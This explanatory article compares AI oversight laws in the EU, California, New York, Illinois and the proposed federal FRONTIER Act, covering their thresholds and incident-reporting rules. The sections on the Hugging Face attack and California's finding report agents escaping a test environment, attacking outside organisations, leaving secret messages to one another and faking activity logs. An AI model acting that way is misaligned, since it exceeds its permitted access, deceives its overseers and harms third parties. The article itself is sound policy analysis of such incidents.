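# Binding oversight of AI deployment: investigation powers, incident reporting, suspensions, penalties and public-interest oversight

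## What binding oversight consists of, and which AI laws provide it

Binding oversight of AI deployment is the use of law to control how companies release and run AI systems. It can allow a public authority to require a company to assess a system's dangers, disclose what it finds, report accidents and, under some laws, take the system off the market. Until 2025, developers in the United States and Europe handled the most serious risks of their models, such as help with building biological weapons or cyberattacks carried out without human direction, mainly under their own policies. European Union duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products, began to apply in August 2025. A California law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

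The American laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In the New York and Illinois statutes, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. Companies also run models inside their own organisations for testing and research, before or without releasing them. A serious accident in July 2026 happened during this kind of internal use.

### Voluntary commitments and binding duties

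A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can change or drop without breaking the law. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, frontier developers made joint commitments on safety assessments, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and release decisions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists these alongside a safety pledge that Chinese companies signed through an industry alliance.

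Many developers also published a safety framework, a written account of how the company assesses and limits severe risks. In the findings that open the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators describe these frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers established voluntarily. But they find that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, and conclude that disclosure has to be mandatory and standardised.

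A duty is binding if breaching it has legal consequences. Under New York's RAISE Act, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. If the developer fails to follow its framework or makes materially false statements about its compliance, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which requires no criminal conviction.

The developer still decides most of what its framework contains. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, but it does not set a level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model. A developer may also rewrite its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days. Awkwardly, a developer with a demanding framework runs a greater risk of enforcement by the Attorney General than one with a vague framework,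 because it has more commitments it could breach.

### The five elements of a working regime

To reliably change what a company does, a law needs a duty, a way to learn of breaches, a power to decide, a consequence, and someone to whom the regulator answers.

The duty has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken it. An outsider can easily check whether a company published a report before releasing a model, but not whether it managed catastrophic risk well. That difference helps explain why the state laws mostly require companies to write, publish or file documents.

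Regulators can learn of breaches with the least effort by making companies report their own failures. New York and Illinois both require developers to report serious AI events, which they call critical safety incidents. Self-reporting works only if the company notices the event and admits it, so both states also accept reports from the public, and Illinois forbids employers to retaliate against staff who disclose violations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has stronger powers, since it can demand documents or access to the model itself.

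A power to decide is the authority to order a company to repair a fault, limit who can use a model, or switch the model off. New York's law resembles this in barring large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but it falls well short of a power to decide. The statement gives names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the act does not require the office that receives it to judge whether the model is safe.

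The consequence is what a company loses by ignoring the duty or the decision. Without one, a legal duty works much like a recommendation, as happened in the EU for a year. The EU's obligations covered new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office spent that year supporting companies and holding technical discussions with them.

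The regulator also needs oversight, because it may be inactive, short of staff or too close to the companies it supervises. From January 2028, New York's supervising office must report every year to the governor and the majority and minority leaders of the legislature. It will give incident data only in anonymised and aggregated form. The state exempts individual incident reports from its public-records law, so a journalist investigating how the office handled a particular incident will have no right to the file.

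### The main laws and bills in December 2026

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Responsible authority | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office | Documentation; for the riskiest models also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State authorities, including the Attorney General | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
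| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, disclosure statements |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits |
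| China, rules for particular AI services | In force, as separate measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Generative AI, labelling of generated content, human-like chat services |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | General AI statute |
| United States, FRONTIER Act | Bill; introduced 23 July 2026, revisions published 19 November | Would be the Department of Commerce | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders |

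Older descriptions of the New York law are out of date. The legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers amended it at once. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributed the softening to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties. Hochul signed Senate bill 8828, which repeals and replaces the first version, on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists changes including a revenue threshold identical to California's and maximum penalties one tenth of the original.

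Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, and as the first US state AI law to require independent audits of compliance. The Act requires incident reporting, registration with the state and transparency reports for new models from 1 January 2027. Developers do not have to adopt and follow a safety framework, or undergo audits, until 1 January 2028, so Illinois cannot penalise a developer for departing from its own framework before then. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force among the three.

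The EU rules also take effect in stages. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A later amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the AI Act's main requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models, to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Office now has a full set of powers over general-purpose models, up to requesting that a provider withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and may use formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. It is hard to predict how readily it will do so.

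China regulates AI service by service, while South Korea has a single general statute. Qiao and colleagues cite Chinese measures on generative AI (2023), labelling (2025) and human-like interactive services (2026), followed in May 2026 by policy guidance on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

The FRONTIER Act is not yet binding. Six members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to committee the same day. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a markup in September. In a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Lori Trahan, another sponsor, published revisions to the bill on 19 November.

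The original version of the bill has all five elements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes duties that increase with the developer's size, incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and penalties for violations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use by temporary emergency order. A developer could contest the order at a hearing and in court, and Congress would receive every order. None of the three state laws creates a comparable power to stop a model. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

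Across a wider group of countries, governments have made more progress with rules than with the means of applying them. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for laws and policies, and more than half had them for coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and about a fifth had them for controls on deployment.

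These figures deserve moderate weight. Public documents show that an arrangement exists, but they don't show that it works. The indicator for deployment controls mixes technical capacity with legal authority, so it only loosely measures the power to decide. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which develop AI. Qiao and colleagues say their results are not a ranking. Even so, the gap between writing rules and hearing about incidents is wide enough that it would remain after allowing for considerable measurement error.

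### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running AI agents in tests when they reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts open-source AI. Much of the detail comes from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which sets out the state's case against OpenAI. Its contents are allegations that the state would have to prove in court.

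The Attorney General says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved several hundred agents acting in coordination. The agents ran on experimental models, and OpenAI should have contained them within its research environment. The state also alleges that during such experiments OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections that it builds into its public models.

According to the Attorney General, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources.

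The public learned of the attack from OpenAI's statements and press reports, and by 23 July members of Congress were discussing it openly. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Erin Houchin, who did not name the company, describing an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". Houchin said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

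The models were experimental, so a law that applies only from public release would not have covered them. The victim raised the alarm. If the agents had attacked an organisation with weaker security staff, OpenAI might have learned of the attack even later, and a duty to report incidents has no effect until someone knows that one has occurred.

### How far other sectors are comparable

Aviation, medicines, nuclear power, cars, banking, workplace safety and data protection all have long records of binding oversight. A rule that worked in one of these sectors is evidence for AI only to the extent that the conditions behind its success also hold for AI. These conditions include whether harm is visible, whether investigators can trace its cause, how fast the product changes, and who holds the expertise. A sector may be a good guide for some oversight powers but not others.

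AI harms can be as visible as an air crash or as hidden as a leak of personal data, which can go unnoticed for years even by the people whose data it is. Bad advice to one chatbot user may leave no public trace, and OpenAI failed to detect a large attack by its own agents. According to the California Attorney General, the company has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Aviation reporting schemes depend on pilots and air traffic controllers who witness near misses as they happen, but an AI developer may have to build monitoring before it can detect incidents to report.

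The cause of harm is hardest to trace when a model is one of several contributors. Investigators of a plane crash have wreckage and flight recorders, but a doctor often cannot tell whether a drug or the underlying illness killed a particular patient, so medicines regulators compare large groups of people. AI is closer to medicines when a person asks a model for help, uses other software to act on the answer and injures a third party. The New York and Illinois definitions of catastrophic risk exclude harm from information that was already public in substantially similar form, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Investigators would therefore need to establish what the model added. This is easier after an attack by autonomous agents, provided that the developer has kept its logs, although engineers may still be unable to explain why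 the model behaved as it did.

AI models can change faster than medicines or nuclear plants, which limits what can be learned from how those are regulated. A long examination of a tablet before approval stays valid for years because the formula stays the same, whereas a developer can alter a model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. The New York State Senate text requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves each developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. A model that a company runs on its own servers is easier to correct than a car, because the company can change or withdraw it centrally, while a carmaker has to bring in thousands of vehicles for repair. The company loses that advantage once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine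 how it turns inputs into outputs.

AI differs from the older sectors most in who has the expertise. Aviation inspectors and bank examiners belong to professions that exist outside the companies they inspect. Frontier AI developers employ many of the people who understand the models, and only the developers have routine access to unreleased ones. Qiao and colleagues found stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits in fewer than 40% of the 24 countries they studied. Illinois will require auditors to have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier-model safety, and the developers are the main competitors for those specialists. If passed, the FRONTIER Act would have federally licensed private organisations assess the largest developers. It would also direct the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report each year on whether those organisations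 remain independent of the AI industry.

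## Deciding which companies, models and events the law covers

An AI law applies only to the companies, models and events that fit its definitions. Legislators want those definitions to pick out dangerous models, but the definitions have to use criteria that a company can check before it acts and a regulator can check afterwards. The measures that are easiest to check, such as computing power and revenue, are only loosely related to danger.

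### Computing power

The most common measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act start at 10²⁶, ten times higher.

A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so it learns early whether the law will apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number. The Commission concedes that this number is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and does not use it alone to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its usual test is 10²³ training operations plus the ability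 to generate language or to turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech does not meet the definition. An unusually versatile model can qualify even if it was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations.

Compute thresholds miss models that become powerful in other ways. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending more computation each time the model answers. The last needs no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or generates many candidate answers, which would put the second model below both the American and the European thresholds. Ansari still considers compute useful as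 a first screen for models that deserve a closer look.

Cheaper hardware causes the opposite error. As the price of computation falls, more companies cross a fixed compute threshold, including some whose models are ordinary by then.

### Revenue and development spending

SB 53 uses both compute and revenue to decide which duties a developer has. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties, but only a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish and follow a safety framework. A revenue test spares universities and small firms that could not afford a compliance department, but it also exempts a company that raises billions from investors and trains a powerful model before it has much to sell.

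The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well. The July bill text on Representative Trahan's website has three tiers:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A large frontier developer also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending.
- A very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending.

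The money figures are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates, so a company cannot lower its total by splitting itself up. All frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model. Large ones must also have a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government. Very large ones must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor federally licensed under the bill.

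A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of investors' money and earned nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, although the $50 million revenue test is low enough that few companies with a product would fail it. Cheaper training weakens the spending test, because a company that matches a rival's model for a fifth of the cost may never reach $1 billion. The test also weakens as models use more computation when they run, because the bill counts money spent on development, training, modification, security and evaluation but seems to leave out the cost of running a finished model for customers.

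### Tested capability and type of use

A law could instead cover any model that is shown by testing to have a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. This would cover cheaply trained models, as well as models that rely on long computation when they answer, if testers allow them the same computation. However, no one would know whether the law applies to a model until someone tests it. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to test badly, and a capability that testers fail to draw out will not count.

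The EU supplements its compute threshold with an assessment of capability. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, using criteria that include benchmark results and numbers of users. This lets the law cover some capable models that efficient training keeps below the threshold, but the Commission has to designate each model individually and can do so only after noticing it.

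Rules based on use cover a system because of what it is used for, such as screening job applicants. They apply regardless of how much the model cost to train or how much computation it uses to answer, which makes them the most durable of these boundaries. They suit harms that arise in a known setting. A general-purpose agent that attacks a company during a test is hard to place under any listed use, so a law organised by use may not cover it.

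### Which harms count as catastrophic

The American laws also limit the dangers that a developer must consider. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives "50+" people, but the text of the Act requires more than 50. SB 53 uses the same figures as the Act.

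The federal bill requires the harm to arise in one of three ways. The model might give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Falls in a company's share price do not count as property damage.

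The phrase "single incident" excludes harm that is large only when added up across many incidents. If a model helped a thousand unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such figures. It refers to risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the Union market. This covers more kinds of harm but makes it harder for a company to predict what the regulator will count.

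### Three invented developers

Examples show the differences most clearly. Alder, a hypothetical company, sells a chatbot worldwide. Its model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The company earned $8 billion last year. Over three years, it has earned $15 billion and spent $30 billion on development.

Birch has trained a model that only its own researchers use, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Birch earns $20 million a year from research contracts, or $60 million over three years, and has spent $3 billion.

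In Europe and America, Cedar sells a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The model does as well as Alder's on difficult tasks by computing for much longer on each question. Cedar earned $900 million last year and has spent $700 million over three years.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Large developer; all duties | Presumed systemic risk | Very large |
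| Birch | Frontier developer, but not large; no framework required | Disputed, because the model is unreleased | Large |
| Cedar | Outside | Presumed systemic risk | Outside |

Neither American instrument covers Cedar, even though its product is as capable as Alder's. If Cedar had used only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, it would have escaped the European presumption too, and the Commission would have had to designate the model individually. The laws differ most in how they treat Birch, partly because of money and partly because it does not release its model to others.

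### Models that a company uses internally

Internal use is the hardest boundary to draw because a model can move from experiment to everyday work without a product launch or similar event. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the difference matters because companies often run internal versions without the training that makes public models refuse harmful requests. Companies may also give these versions access to private code or let them start training runs. Customers, journalists and outside researchers cannot report faults in these versions because they never see them. Pistillo (2025) reports in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

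SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, defines deployment as release to a third party, so public reports on new models do not cover those used only internally. But large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and must normally send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of that risk every three months. They must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define "extensively". A developer could measure it by hours of use, number of staff or reliance on the output, and the duty would start on a different date under each measure.

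The FRONTIER Act goes further, requiring a framework to cover any decision to use a model internally, even if the use is not extensive. The independent assessment of very large developers expressly includes internal use, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend that use in an emergency. According to Kwon and Casper, a different federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit deployment by developers that had not complied with its evaluation programme, but it defines "deploy" as releasing a model outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition could not apply to a model that stayed inside.

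The FRONTIER Act still has one gap. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, and deployment again means making the model available to third parties. A developer could therefore retrain an internal model every day without making a substantial modification. Kwon and Casper describe how such small changes might add up between quarterly summaries until the model in use barely resembles the one the company assessed.

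### Whether the EU Act reaches a model that escapes from a test

The European Commission now has to decide whether its law applies to two escapes. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing in summer 2026 and attacked three outside organisations. The Commission has asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

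Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the arguments from both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The Act's text strongly supports him. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market.

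An unnamed Commission official accepts that the Office will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but argues that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having a rule that covers escaped models, but the Act's duties for models start when a provider places a model on the market, and the provider did not intend the escape. Stanciuc reports a second theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

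Pistillo's chapter, last updated before the attacks, offers a more technical route. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Internal models usually need tools and permissions to be useful, so a company that gives a model both and puts it to work may have placed it on the market without selling it. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, support this argument. They include a model used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But under the same recital, a provider's obligations do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to such a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

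Much therefore depends on what the models were doing before they escaped. If employees already relied on them for commercial work, Pistillo's reading is persuasive, and Kwon and Casper agree that the testing exemption would not cover such use. If the models were only the subjects of an experiment, Scannell's reading fits the text better. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, but this finding does not establish how the company had been using the model. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

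### The 2018 change to American bank thresholds

Legislators can change which companies a law covers by moving a size threshold, as Congress did in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter rules for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These rules covered capital, ready cash and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a recession. In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for groups between $100 billion and $250 billion if it saw a need.

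In 2019 the Federal Reserve used this discretion to keep some rules for the middle group and relax others. For example, it moved most of these banks from supervisory stress tests every year to every two years. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was in the middle group.

The threshold determined which rules the bank faced, though people still disagree about whether stricter ones would have saved it. Defenders of the 2018 law can fairly answer that the Federal Reserve could have been tougher but chose not to be. However, discretion to regulate companies below the threshold helps only if the regulator is willing to use it. A bank's total assets also don't measure how quickly its depositors might leave, just as training compute doesn't measure what a model can do when given a day to work on a problem.

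### Who may change a threshold, and how fast

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted. A new threshold would need a public rulemaking and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication.

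Only Congress could lower the compute threshold, which fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them.

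## Requiring companies to report incidents

An incident-reporting duty requires a company to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong with its system. Regulators depend on these duties because the company usually learns of the problem first. A Stanford University group that tracks transparency in the industry found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly report incidents by choice, according to CalMatters, a news organisation that covers Californian government.

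*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and describes their design along seven dimensions. These include who reports to whom, how far a danger must have materialised before it must be reported, and what happens after a report arrives. Drafting choices on these points determined whether OpenAI had to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face.

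### The choices in a reporting rule

A legislature has to choose what triggers a compulsory report. The trigger can be actual harm, such as an injury, or a dangerous event whatever its outcome, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A harm trigger produces few reports, most of them important, but the regulator hears nothing until someone is hurt. An event trigger gives earlier warning but produces more reports and more argument about what counts. The FRONTIER Act, in the introduced text listed on LegiScan, makes "loss of control" of a frontier model reportable without defining the phrase, so it is unclear whether an agent that reaches a forbidden web page for two seconds during a test would qualify.

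The duty can fall on the developer, on businesses that build products with the model, or on both. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that RAISE and California's SB 53 place obligations only on model developers. A hospital or bank that runs someone else's model may see the harm first, but neither law requires it to report. California does let any member of the public file a report. Its emergency services office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

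Reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. SB 53 requires developers to report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident. The FRONTIER Act requires a report within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That starting point makes it harder for a developer to postpone the report by prolonging an internal inquiry. Short deadlines produce incomplete reports, so both texts let developers amend them.

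California's form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally. The federal bill requires much the same information and lets the Under Secretary of Commerce add to the list by regulation. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers also report the chain of events, their response and an analysis of the root cause. A regulator with only the Californian form could count incidents but would struggle to learn why they happen.

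Legislators also have to decide who can read the reports. California exempts them from its public-records law, though the emergency services office or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The federal bill limits access to officials who need the information and any state attorney general who opts in to receive reports.

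A regulator could learn from near misses before anyone is harmed, but they are the easiest incidents to conceal. A developer that reports one may be giving the authorities evidence that it broke its own safety framework, and the reporting sections of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not protect it from penalties in exchange for reporting. The federal bill relies instead on penalties for failing to report of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

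| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Injury or death from loss of control or from access to model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for imminent danger to life | Officials; anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
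| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely as in California | Frontier developer, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Officials; anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | Loss of control or access to weights, even without injury; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Frontier developer, to the Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, for imminent danger to life | Federal officials and state attorneys general who opt in; anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
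| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authorities bound by confidentiality |
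| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatory whose model poses systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Authorities bound by confidentiality |

The AI Act legally requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code sets the deadlines in days. Article 73 will matter mainly once the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027.

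### One incident, day by day

Suppose Alder, a fictional developer of a widely sold chatbot, is testing an agent that runs on a model it already sells in Europe and America. The agent leaves the test environment and breaks into the computer systems of a hospital in Dublin. Assume that all the instruments are in force, that Alder has signed the Code, and that New York, like California, counts a loss of control as an incident only if it injures someone.

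| Day | Event | Effect on Alder's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent enters the hospital's network | None |
| 4 | Alder's monitoring software flags odd traffic; an engineer takes it for a fault and closes the alert | None |
| 9 | The hospital contacts Alder, whose logs confirm the intrusion | FRONTIER Act and Code deadlines start |
| 12 | | FRONTIER Act report due |
| 13 | Alder learns that the agent altered a drug record and that a patient came to serious harm | SB 53 and RAISE deadlines start |
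| 14 | | Code's first report on the breach due; 24-hour notices due under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act if other altered records still endanger patients |
| 16 | | RAISE report due |
| 28 | | SB 53 report due; Code's deadline for reporting the injury |

Article 73 adds no reporting duty, because a general-purpose agent under test is not a high-risk system. The federal report would arrive 16 days before the Californian one. If the patient had not been harmed, Alder would probably not have had to report the incident to California, even though the agent would have behaved the same way.

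Alder also has to report to several authorities in different formats while its engineers are still trying to contain the damage. SB 53 partly addresses this problem because it lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated rule also satisfies the state's requirement.

### California's finding on the Hugging Face attack

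The first serious test of SB 53 came seven months after it took effect. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

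AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statutory definition, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The agents attacked another company's servers, causing no known injury.

Another is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the event falls outside this definition because it didn't cause death or bodily injury.

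The definition also covers "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack involved the kinds of conduct the law lists under catastrophic risk, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nothing reported about the attack suggests losses near the 50 casualties or $1 billion that the law requires for a risk to count as catastrophic.

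The remaining category is the hardest to rule out. It applies if a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", and it doesn't require an injury. Mission Local's account of an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes agents that left secret messages for one another and also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a monitor.

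KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. The better argument against a duty to report rests on the final condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable people could disagree about whether faked logs during a real cyberattack meet that condition. A developer that reads it narrowly has little to fear, because the office that receives the reports has said that the attack fell below the threshold.

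The office has a fair point that a state emergency agency should not receive a report of every stolen password. But in this case the AI model carried out the attack, and the legislature passed SB 53 partly out of concern about AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. His claim is plausible because SB 1047 did not require an injury for something to count as a safety incident. Its definition included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

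Confidentiality made the finding harder to assess, because an outsider who sees no reports cannot tell whether there were no qualifying incidents, companies failed to report them, or the reports were filed confidentially. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Although OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, California's Attorney General opened an investigation and sued the company in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But by then Hugging Face and OpenAI had both published accounts of the attack. If they hadn't, the state might have had nothing to investigate.

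### The amendments proposed since

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed. Its proposal would extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines such an incident as anything a model does that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

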